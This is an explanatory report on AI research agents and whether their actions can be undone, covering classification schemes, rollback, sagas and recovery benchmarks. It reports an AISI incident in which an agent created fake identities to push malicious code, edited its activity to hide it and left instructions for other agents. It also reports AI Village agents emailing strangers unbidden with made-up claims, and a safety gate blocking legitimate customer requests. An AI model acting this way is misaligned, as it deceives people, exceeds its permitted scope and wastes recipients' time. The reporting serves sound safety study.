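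Most research software is not meant to cause harm, but ordinary errors in it spread in the same way. Suppose the chemist's agent publishes a small package that converts instrument readings into yields, and the package contains a units error. Twenty groups install it. The developers of a popular analysis tool then build the package into their software, and 300 more groups get the faulty conversion when they install the tool. Most of those groups have never heard of the chemist.

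She can release a corrected version the same afternoon, and automatic updates will deliver it to many of those groups through the same connections that spread the error. In this respect, faulty code is easier to repair than a leaked idea. But some groups stay on one version so they can reproduce their old analyses, and they will keep the mistake until somebody tells them. The new version also can't correct a yield that another group has already published or used to choose its next experiment.

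### Pressure on a software maintainer

A message from an agent takes up someone's time as soon as they read it, and it can do more damage if the agent is trying to deceive them. *Incident Report* (August 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides the clearest evidence. It covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

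In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also messaged other people directly and attached harmful files to some of the messages.

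These figures come from cyber evaluations in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so they don't show how often a laboratory's research agent would behave like this. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI can't yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

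AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within an hour. The institute then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. But the maintainer had already spent time examining the code and dealing with contributors who did not exist, and could reasonably be more suspicious of the next newcomer, even a genuine one.

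One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used these before anyone removed them, much as Opus 4.7 had picked up the method in pull request 287.

Because the activity was edited, a reviewer who looks only at the public page may see a milder version than the maintainer saw. To see the original, she needs a log that the agent cannot change or a copy from the person who received the message.

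### Thank-you notes nobody asked for

Agents can impose on people without being malicious. In the AI Village, a long-running public experiment by the non-profit Sage, a group of agents, each with its own computer and email account, pursue goals set by the operators. The log on the project's website, AI Digest, records more than 50 emails to charities and other non-governmental organisations in October 2025, when the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty, and no replies. It records more than 120 emails in November promoting a puzzle game. A language model wrote the log's summaries, and the log carries a warning that they may contain mistakes.

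Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, quotes the operators' own count, published that November. Over two weeks, the project's Claude agents sent about 300 emails to such organisations and to games journalists. Most contained factual errors or made-up claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so many of the emails probably reached nobody.

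On Christmas Day, the project's AI agents had the goal of doing random acts of kindness. Within half an hour, Claude Opus 4.5 sent thank-you notes to Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike, three well-known programming language designers. Pike responded furiously in public. According to the project's own summary, quoted in the It's FOSS article *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, and van Rossum also complained.

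Willison, a programmer, reconstructed the email to Pike from the project's published logs. It was an unfinished draft for about six minutes, during which anyone watching could have deleted it without consequence. After sending it, the agent checked that a confirmation had appeared on the screen and that its sent folder had grown from 58 to 59 messages, but neither check concerned whether Pike would want the email.

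Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied to Willison that the operators had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. He thought they should probably have done so earlier, when the agents began writing to organisations about poverty. He expected that the emails had wasted very little time, but admitted that people had reacted more negatively than the team predicted.

Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the operators later went further and now require approval before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people. The agent must submit the recipient and the content, and the operators approve the request only if the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. They made this change because the agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it. Agents still don't need approval to reply to people who wrote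 to them first or to contact other AI systems.

This arrangement depends partly on the agents' cooperation, since the operators tell them to ask and, after a refusal, tell them not to go ahead. Willison at first thought that disabling the email accounts would be better than an instruction, but then realised that an agent with an unrestricted browser could register for another account, so some instruction was necessary anyway.

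He also disagrees with the operators about what went wrong. Their November post focused on errors in the emails, but he objects to letting agents write to strangers without human review, even when the message is accurate. Pike's reaction supports this objection, because Pike was angry that a machine had thanked him at all and did not complain of any mistake.

Similar messages were still arriving in 2026. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces two that Schneier received. The sender of one described itself as a Claude agent with a server, $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It listed three rules about its operator's identity, forged documents and pretending to be human. The operator had limited the agent's money and time, but none of the rules limited how many strangers it could email. Sending another email costs an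 agent almost nothing, so a spending cap does very little to protect recipients.

### An experiment with consent and withdrawal agreed in advance

The Japanese company Sakana AI took more care when it tested whether papers written by its research agent could pass peer review. The agent, The AI Scientist-v2, produced the ideas, code, experiments and text. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), people then chose three papers and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

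The team obtained permission from the conference's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the study. The organisers told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. Everyone involved agreed beforehand that the team would withdraw the AI-generated papers after review, whatever their scores. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that they wanted to avoid setting a precedent for publishing such work before the field had standards for it. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* also reports the organisers' permission and the withdrawal.

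One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. Whether the workshop would have accepted it is slightly less certain than some accounts suggest. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) write in *The AI Scientist-v2* that it would have been accepted had a human written it, and Lu and colleagues quote the organisers as thinking so "in all likelihood". But because of the planned withdrawal, the organisers never carried out the final stage of review, and Sakana AI acknowledges that they could in theory have rejected the paper then.

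The agreement kept the papers out of the workshop's published record and off the conference's public review site. It was not meant to keep their contents secret, since Sakana AI released all three papers itself, along with its own reviews of them. The team had arranged to reverse only the submission, and could do so reliably because the organisers had agreed in advance. OpenAI had no such agreement with the speedrun's contestants when it closed pull request 287.

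The withdrawal could not give the reviewers their time back. If the other two papers also had three reviewers each, reviewers wrote nine reviews of papers that the workshop was never going to publish. The team had discussed this burden with the organisers and submitted only three papers to avoid overburdening reviewers, but those were still 7% of the papers the workshop reviewed. Lu and colleagues warn that automated papers could overwhelm peer review. Promising to withdraw the papers afterwards would not prevent that, because the reviewers would already have read them.

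## How can actions be classified by whether they can be undone?

A person can sort the five steps of the chemist's week into restorable, compensable and irreversible in a few minutes. An agent may take hundreds of steps a day, so a laboratory that wants to stop only some of them needs rules that software can apply before each one. Three research groups published such rules in 2026. They agree on how to classify reading a file and publishing one, but disagree on several actions in between, including emailing.

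### Learned resets and broken vases

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A robot trained this way often needs a person to put everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second controller to do the resetting. Before the robot acts, the reset controller estimates its chance of returning to the start afterwards. If the chance is too low, the program cancels the action and the reset controller takes over. In a small simulated grid, raising the minimum acceptable chance from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of resets that needed outside help by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task.

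The reset controller still misses some traps early in training. These misses are acceptable in a simulator, but a research agent can't be allowed to cause leaks to learn their effects. The 2026 schemes therefore rely on advance descriptions of each action.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead of blocking the action. The obvious penalty depends on whether the agent can still get to the state it would have been in if it had done nothing. But this penalty reaches its maximum when the agent breaks one vase, so breaking a hundred costs no more. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many possibilities the action closes off:

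penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(a, x), 0)

Here a is the state after the action, and b is the state if the agent had done nothing at that step. The sum runs over all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can ever reach x and 0 if it can't. A room with two vases, each whole or broken, has four states. While both vases are whole, the agent can still reach all four. Once it has broken one, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both leaves one reachable state and gives a penalty of 0.75.

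Comparing the agent's action with doing nothing keeps the penalty from encouraging the agent to block irreversible events that would happen without it. In a simulated conveyor-belt restaurant, agents whose penalty was based on the starting state took a dish off the belt before a customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible too. The formula can't be applied directly to a laboratory, since nobody can list every state a laboratory might be in. But the finding also applies to the newer schemes, because a yes-or-no test of reversibility ignores the size of the damage.

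### Five classes, from R0 to R4

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of software agents into five Reversibility Classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The acting party can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
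| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects also belong here | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys something for good or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without a person's authorisation |

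R1, R2 and R4 correspond to restorable, compensable and irreversible actions. R1 is the hardest to qualify for, because it has three conditions:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The acting party can write that state back without another person's help. If only the university's IT department can restore the backup, the action isn't R1.
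3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log that lists the old values may meet the first condition and still fail the other two.

R3 covers two different kinds of action, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. Some are R3 because the agent would need a person to repair their effects, and others because the scheme classifies every action of their kind as R3. For example, a robot that moves an empty plate between shelves has changed a physical object, so the move is R3 even if the robot could move the plate back in ten seconds.

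When an action's class is in doubt, the scheme usually picks the more cautious one. If an action has several effects, the highest class applies. If the software doesn't recognise a tool and has no trusted description of it, the tool counts as R4. A laboratory can lower an action to R1 by saving a copy first, but the original class returns unless the software receives confirmation that the copy exists before the action goes ahead. A laboratory can also lower other classes if it records a reason, but it can never lower the class of an action that still discloses information.

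A class describes what happens if the tool works as requested. An order for four bottles may be R2, but the class doesn't account for the possibility that a faulty ordering system buys forty.

### A ratio for whole tasks

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) addresses a different problem, users who change their minds while an agent is still working. It separates what the agent believes from the state of the world. Software can always roll the agent's notes back to an earlier point, but it can only partly roll back the world. If the chemist switches to a different additive on Wednesday, her agent can drop everything it has concluded about the old one, but the reagent order is still with the supplier.

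Their four classes apply only to the world:

- **Idempotent** actions, such as reading a file, don't change it. (Programmers normally use the word for any action that has no further effect when repeated.)
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable.
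- **Irreversible** actions can't be compensated, or only at a prohibitive cost.

The reversibility ratio of a task is the share of its available tools that fall into the first two classes. If the chemist's agent has five tools that search, read, query, draft and save private code, and five that order, email, pay, publish and run plates, the ratio is 5/10, or 0.5. She can calculate it before the agent does anything and treat a low ratio as a warning that the task will be hard to correct halfway through.

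The ratio is easy to distort, though. If she adds five more search tools, it rises to 10/15, or 0.67, although the agent can send the same emails as before. Zhai and colleagues also derive a minimum from the ratio: in a run of n steps, they expect at least (1 − ratio) × n steps to have a negative effect that no planning can avoid. At a ratio of 0.5, that is ten steps out of 20. But this minimum follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, and a research agent may well search a hundred times for each order it places.

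Their experiments partly support the ratio. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, the user changed the request partway through, and a language model graded the final result from 1 to 5. With a ratio of 1, an agent that repaired the conflicting steps scored 3.70, against 3.89 for an ideal agent that had known the new request from the start. The gap was wider at every lower ratio, but it shrank as the ratio fell further, from 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75 to 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. (The paper's text puts the last gap at 0.87, which doesn't match its table.) This suggests that having any tools with lasting effects matters more than their exact share.

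Zhai and colleagues leave out the computing and time an agent uses, because nobody can get them back and they don't affect where to roll back to. This makes sense for a user deciding how to continue, but less sense for a reviewer who wants to know how much of them the agent has used, like the chemist who was billed $1,860 for machines that crashed all weekend.

### POLAR looks for a way back before acting

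*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that, before an agent takes an action, looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it. A person first writes down how each tool affects the things it handles, using five kinds of relation. Each relation has a score between 0 and 1, which depends partly on a weight for that person's confidence.

| What the person writes about a tool | Score |
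|---|---|
| Another tool undoes it exactly | The confidence weight |
| It can undo its own effect while some condition holds | The confidence weight if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for it, with a named loss such as a fee | The confidence weight × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something that nobody can replenish | 0 |
| It sends something outside, such as a message or a delivery | 0 |

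When an agent proposes an action, POLAR checks the current records and works backwards through the list to build an undo plan. The plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. With full confidence, an order that the supplier will cancel for 15% of the price scores 0.85 and goes through. An order with a 25% cancellation fee scores 0.75, so the gate blocks it.

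POLAR also adds up the losses over a whole plan, but it uses this total only to choose the plan with the smallest loss among those that have passed. Twenty orders that would each lose 15% therefore pass if one would. The plan is untested, because POLAR doesn't run the undo steps or simulate the state they would start from.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It raised the average task reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The largest gains, between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, came from four of the models on the airline tasks. However, the search for an undo plan may not explain these gains. In a separate test with one of the four models, the researchers restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline's list contained none, so POLAR refused almost every change.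 The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The experiment gives no evidence that POLAR's search works better than a near-total ban on changes.

### Eight research actions

None of the three groups classified laboratory work in detail, so the table below applies their definitions to eight actions that an agent like the chemist's might take. The entries for the private commit, the email and the public post follow examples or explicit rules in the papers. Some of the others require interpretation.

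| Action | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the group's yield database | R0 | Idempotent | No entry needed | No |
| Commit code to a private repository | R1 | Reversible | Reversible | No |
| Overwrite a shared spreadsheet after saving a copy | R1, unless an outsider has used the new values | Reversible | Reversible | Yes |
| Order a $400 reagent that can be cancelled for a 10% fee | R2 | Compensable | Compensable, 0.90 | No |
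| Spend $200 on computing | No clear class | Computing time not counted | 0 if the budget can't be replenished | Yes |
| Run a plate with ordinary reagents | R3 | Compensable | Depends on whether the reagents count as replaceable | Yes |
| Email unpublished yields to an outside expert | R4 | Compensable | 0 | Yes |
| Post code in a public repository | R4 | Irreversible | 0 | No |

The classifications disagree most clearly about the email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. This is reasonable for an invitation to a dinner that has since been moved outdoors. But a correction can't make the expert forget which additive the group is testing, so an email that reveals unpublished results fits better in the stricter class. Oddly, Zhai and colleagues treat publishing a report as irreversible but sending it to its reviewers as compensable,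 although the reviewers will remember it too.

The dispute about the plate affects how often the agent must ask for approval. If every plate is R3, the agent has to ask for each one. In GPT-5's project with Ginkgo, that would have meant 480 requests or more than 580, depending on which of the two published plate counts is used. If plates made from ordinary stock are R2, one approved budget can cover all of them. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme lets the laboratory lower the class if it documents a reason. Being able to buy more stock for about $10 seems a good reason, provided that nobody else needs the robot that day.

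The spreadsheet's classification is disputed because of the third condition for R1. The agent can restore every cell, but if a visiting collaborator has already planned an experiment from the new values, restoring the file won't change the plan. The laboratory has to decide before the agent starts whether such a collaborator counts as an outside party.

### How far people agree on the labels

Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a registry of 536 real tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to software. AI systems helped draft and check the labels, which are all still drafts. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 and classified 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence.

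| Class in the registry | Tools | Tools that Sufi rated | Same class | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 536 | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

Most tools only read things, according to the draft labels. Of the 203 with some effect, 115 (57%) are R4 and only 31 are R1. These figures count tools, not how often agents use them, so they don't mean that a fifth of agents' actions are irreversible.

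A mismatch may be an error in the review rather than in the registry, so Waghmare and Sufi warn against reading the 75 matches out of 148 as an accuracy of 51%. Sufi is a coauthor of the paper, and for 139 of the 148 ratings he approved an AI system's proposals in batches. Some of the proposals were wrong. For example, the AI system classed a tool that searches web pages as R0, overlooking an option that lets the tool write a file.

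Many of the differences are also about what the labels should cover. Even if saving a document automatically notifies a colleague, the registry classifies the action only by whether the document can be restored. A reviewer who also considers the notification will choose a higher class, although both labels describe the tool accurately.

The sample isn't representative either, because it includes every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would give a match of about 74%, but that would still only measure agreement between two sets of AI-assisted judgments.

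Sufi kept 58 of the 68 labels at the two ends of the scale (R0 and R4), but only 17 of the 80 in the middle. It seems fairly easy to agree that a tool does nothing or that it does something permanent. But a five-class scheme is only worth its complexity if people can also agree on the middle classes, where it might spare them a request or allow a budget. A much better test would be to have an independent group of reviewers rate the same tools without seeing each other's answers or an AI system's suggestions.

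Tool providers can also classify their own tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's blog, lists four yes-or-no hints they can attach: whether the tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside its own environment. A hint left blank defaults to the riskier answer. Software is supposed to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious provider could falsely label its tool as read-only.

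Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints to their own classes for the 481 tools where they could make the comparison. The hints gave a different class from the registry for 118 tools (25%), higher for 85 and lower for 33. Most of the agreement was on read-only tools. The two sources agreed on only 83 of the 178 tools that the registry lists as having some effect. Ten tools with a read-only hint were R4 in the registry. If the registry is right, an agent that trusted the hints would use these R4 tools without asking.

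None of the four hints covers compensation, so the translation never produces R2. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), on the same blog, counts five separate proposals for new annotations. More hints might make the descriptions more detailed, but the provider would still be describing a tool in general, not what a particular agent is about to do with it.

### Why a tool's name doesn't settle its class

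The details of a request can change its class. The same command, "run plate", might use ordinary stock from the shelf or the last of a patient's biopsy. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class each tool by its broadest effect and add rules that lower the class for specific, harmless requests. These rules have to positively identify a request as harmless, because checking that nothing looks dangerous isn't enough. For instance, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. Their software applied the rules as written in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks don't test whether the rules are right.

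Whether an action can be undone also depends on the environment. Deleting a file can be undone on a drive that keeps old versions but not on one that doesn't. Saving code in a private repository is harmless until a colleague sets up a program that publishes every new version on the group's website. The agent's command stays the same, and perhaps nobody remembers to update its class. Waghmare and Sufi found in their recovery experiments that even closing a browser tab can erase an unsaved draft in one browser and leave it recoverable in another.

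Whether an action can be undone also depends on who sees it. A pull request in the chemist's private repository shows a proposed change only to her own group, whereas pull request 287, in the public speedrun contest, revealed OpenAI's unpublished method to its competitors.

Steps that are harmless separately can also do harm together. Suppose the agent reads a collaborator's unpublished measurements, then types them into a web search to find compounds with the same properties. Both steps look like reading, but the second gives the measurements to the search company. A classifier that looks at one step at a time could label both R0 and miss the disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi's software can therefore track the whole session. Once an agent has read data, every later action that could send data out becomes R4 unless all of its destinations are on an approved list. They tested this on recorded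 runs, and a later section covers what it caught and how many extra approvals it needed.

Spending can build up in a similar way. Classifying each order can't limit the total, so the agent still needs an overall spending cap.

### Why reversibility differs from severity

The thank-you note to Rob Pike was irreversible, but it probably took only a minute of his time and caused him some annoyance. An $80,000 instrument order may be compensable because the supplier will cancel it for a 5% fee, but that still costs the group $4,000. A review gate based only on reversibility class would rank the note as the more serious of the two.

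Scoring the losses doesn't necessarily fix this. If POLAR's curator measures the loss as a share of the price, the $80,000 order scores 0.95, the same as an $80 order with a $4 fee. This is a variant of the vase problem, since the score reflects what share of the price the group could recover but not how large the loss would be. Compensation can also come too late. For example, a supplier may refund a wrong reagent in full after a perishable sample has spoiled waiting for the right one.

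Low reversibility alone isn't a reason to refuse an action. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Their penalty allows for this by weighing the damage against the reward for finishing the task. POLAR's veto doesn't weigh the two. In the simulated shop, it often blocked returns and exchanges because they counted as external side effects, even though customers may legitimately want them. The average reward of one of the stronger models there fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues consider the blocked requests a plausible explanation, but they had no independent labels showing which requests were harmful.

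A laboratory that applied the same veto would block nearly every wet experiment, since most use something up. It would do better to record each action's class, the largest loss it could cause, and whether someone has authorised it. An agent could then use a $10 plate at night without asking if the plate was part of an approved campaign, but it would need a person's approval to use the last piece of a biopsy, even if the test cost less than the plate.

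## How well do rollback and repair work after the action?

When a laboratory classes an action as restorable or compensable, it predicts that someone could correct the action's effects later. Rollback does this by returning a system to a saved earlier state. Compensation leaves the action in the record and counters it with another, such as cancelling an order. The two methods can give different results for the same mistake.

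Suppose the chemist's agent prepares another experiment in three steps. It reserves 40 ml of a solvent in the group's stock database, which showed 50 ml available. It orders a $400 reagent from a supplier that charges a 10% fee to cancel. Then it tries to book the department's mass spectrometer, but the instrument is away for repair until next month, and the experiment is pointless without it.

| Step | Rolling back the stock database | Compensating |
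|---|---|---|
| Reserve 40 ml of solvent | Sets the figure back to 50 ml | Adds 40 ml to the current figure |
| Order the reagent | Leaves the order with the supplier | Cancels the order for $40 |
| Book the instrument | Nothing to undo | Nothing to undo |

Rolling back a research group's stock database doesn't cancel a reagent order, because the supplier has its own database. If the group also keeps its order records in the stock database, rollback makes matters worse by deleting the record of the order, and the group later receives a reagent it has no record of ordering.

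Rollback can also make the solvent figure wrong. If a colleague uses the remaining 10 ml before the booking fails, rollback sets the figure to 50 ml, although only 40 ml is left. Compensation adds 40 ml to the current figure of zero, which gives the correct amount. Neither method can take back an email the agent has sent outside the group.

### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a systematic form of compensation, in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately, and pairs every step with a compensating step C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ to C₁. For example, if an agent reserves solvent (T₁), places an order (T₂) and then fails at T₃, it cancels the order (C₂) and then releases the solvent (C₁). The reverse order matters when a later step relies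 on an earlier one. An agent that opened an account with a supplier and ordered through it has to cancel the order before closing the account.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga pattern to groups of language-model agents. These agents tend to forget early steps in a long task, so SagaLLM keeps a separate record of the data, the completed operations with their compensating steps, and the dependencies between operations. If a flight booking fails, the system uses the record to find and cancel the related hotel and train bookings. The test scenarios include planning a Thanksgiving dinner and coordinating a wedding. They provide stronger evidence about whether the agents keep their plans consistent than about whether a real hotel would accept the cancellation.

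A saga also lets other people see and use the results of each step before the job is finished. While the agent held its reservation, a colleague might have seen 10 ml in the database and ordered more solvent. Releasing the reservation doesn't cancel the colleague's order. Chang and Geng accept this loss of isolation because the usual alternative, locking everything until the job is done, is impractical for work that runs for days across several organisations.

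### When going back destroys someone's work

Waghmare and Sufi's five reversibility classes depend on claims about recovery, and they tested some of those claims on files, code and a small database. In the file tests, an agent edited a text file and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the edit. The first restored the whole file from a saved copy. The second did the same, but only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tried to remove only the agent's changes.

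| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

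Each result held in all four versions of the test. Because the versions differed only in their characters and line endings, the test shows that restoring a whole file can erase later work, but it does not measure how often this would happen. In a further test with the saved copy made unavailable, the gate held back the agent's edit in all four versions.

Similar tests covered Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, where a commit records a new version of a project. Undoing an ordinary commit restored everything measured in both versions of the test. But if the agent had committed while somebody was partway through merging two lines of work, the same undo restored the files and lost Git's record that the next commit should join the two lines. This also happened in both versions.

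In another test, a colleague made a commit after the agent did. A command to undo the latest commit then removed the colleague's commit from the project's current history instead of the agent's. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work wasn't lost. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest one blocked the undo.

The database tests show most clearly how a rollback can destroy someone else's work. An agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. In both versions, the undo command deleted the table and the colleague's row with it. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a program that checked the rollback by comparing the database before and after would have reported complete success.

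Restoring the state from before the agent acted can destroy legitimate work done since, so a recovery test has to check both that the agent's mistake is gone and that everything people did afterwards is still there. *DART* (2026), a study of recovery in agents that use tools, similarly concludes that saved checkpoints are necessary, but that when later work has to survive, the system also needs an explicit rule for which rollbacks it may carry out.

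Waghmare and Sufi had some success with a narrower kind of undo. When the agent changed a value in the database, they saved the old value and restored it only if the row hadn't changed again. This worked in both versions, including when a colleague had edited a different row. When the colleague had edited the same row, the undo left that row unchanged. However, only one person or agent acted at a time in all these tests, so no undo ran while a colleague was saving a change.

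Delay therefore makes even restorable actions harder for the chemist to undo. If she rejects a spreadsheet edit ten minutes after the agent makes it, she can probably restore the old copy safely. If she waits four days, colleagues may have entered measurements in the same file, and someone will have to separate their entries from the agent's.

### An agent that acts only where it can undo

Another approach is to check that an action can be undone before taking it. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud services. The system refuses any action it cannot undo, or changes the action into one it can. If an agent tries to delete a file, for example, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead.

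A repair proceeds like a transaction in a database:

1. STRATUS records the state of the affected parts of the service.
2. One agent runs a plan of at most 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. The system compares the severity of the fault before and after. Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, breaches of the service's promised performance, and machines out of action.
4. If severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the service has crashed, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, latest first.

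STRATUS, using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab. The best of the other agents solved six.

Tests of two reduced versions of STRATUS show how much undo contributed. Limited to one attempt, it solved two of the 13 problems. When it could retry but not undo its failed attempts, it solved three, compared with nine for the full system. Retrying without undo also took longer than the full system and cost slightly more, at $0.93 per problem against $0.88. With so few problems, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between three and nine is large, and Chen and colleagues' explanation, that failed repairs leave the service harder to fix, is plausible. A stronger model might need fewer attempts and so gain less from undo.

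STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems on a second benchmark, but this result is harder to interpret because in eight problems it relied on the simulated faults disappearing when it restarted the affected components. A real configuration error would usually remain after a restart. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that several operators now use language-model agents on live services, but every report of how well they work comes from the operator that built the agent.

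Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between transactions never rises above its starting level. The proof assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they acknowledge is hard when an application keeps its own data or deals with outside services. The proof also doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. In one of their examples, a bad plan raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The other agents never see the severity at 30, but customers who tried to use the service in those minutes were presumably affected.

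A research group could copy parts of STRATUS's design, such as having agents archive every file they would otherwise delete, which only takes extra storage. The lock is harder to copy because it relies on transactions being short and software checking the result immediately. A research group can't lock its stock database from Monday until a chemist reads the report on Friday. Refusing every action that has no undo would block most wet experiments, as POLAR's veto would.

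### Restoring the agent doesn't restore the world

Many agent programs save checkpoints, copies of the agent's conversation and working state, so that the agent can resume after a crash or a user can rewind it and try something else. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state but doesn't undo the effects its later actions had on other people. The restored agent also has no record of those actions, so it may well repeat them.

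Ordinary software's standard protection against duplicate requests is to give each one a unique reference number. If the program resends a request after a crash, it uses the same number, so the bank or supplier ignores the repeat. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that this fails if a language model rewrites the request with a new number. The supplier then receives two valid orders and ships both.

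In a small experiment with simulated services, Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a checkpoint just before an outside action. The agent repeated the action in all 10 trials, while 10 trials without a restore produced no repeats. They placed the checkpoints to expose the problem, so this isn't an estimate of how often it happens in normal use. They also found user reports of duplicated or stale effects in 12 agent programs, including emails sent twice and repeated charges.

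Rollback can restore used approvals in the same way. If the chemist approves one purchase and the agent is then rolled back to just before it made that purchase, the approval appears unused. Simulated services accepted the approval a second time if they checked only whether it was genuine, but refused it if they kept their own list of used approvals.

Zheng and colleagues propose recording outside actions in a log that the restore doesn't change. If the restored agent repeats a request, the software returns the earlier answer without repeating the action. If the agent asks for something different, the software stops it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. A second language model would decide whether two requests mean the same thing, and it could be wrong. The team had not yet built or tested the system.

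Agents also repeat actions even when no restore has taken place. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a common network fault in which a service carries out a request but its confirmation never arrives. The agent sees an error and can't tell whether, for example, a payment went through. Without the fault, two small open models completed 84% of runs. When the researchers repeated those successful runs with the fault, the models recovered in only 47%. Agents that simply sent the request again caused a duplicate in 53% of all their trials.

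Newer commercial models (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2) did no better. On the four tasks where the researchers could place the fault at three different moments, recovery depended heavily on the timing:

| When the fault occurs | Recovered by sending the request again | Recovered by checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything changes | 77% | 77% |
| Part-way through the change | 0% | 26% |
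| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Recovery is worst in the middle row because the agent faces a half-finished change and often has no tool to finish or reverse it. All the recoveries in that row came from a single task, where the agent could look up what already existed and continue. In the other three tasks, checking what existed wasn't enough to recover. One, for instance, left a lock file that the agent couldn't remove.

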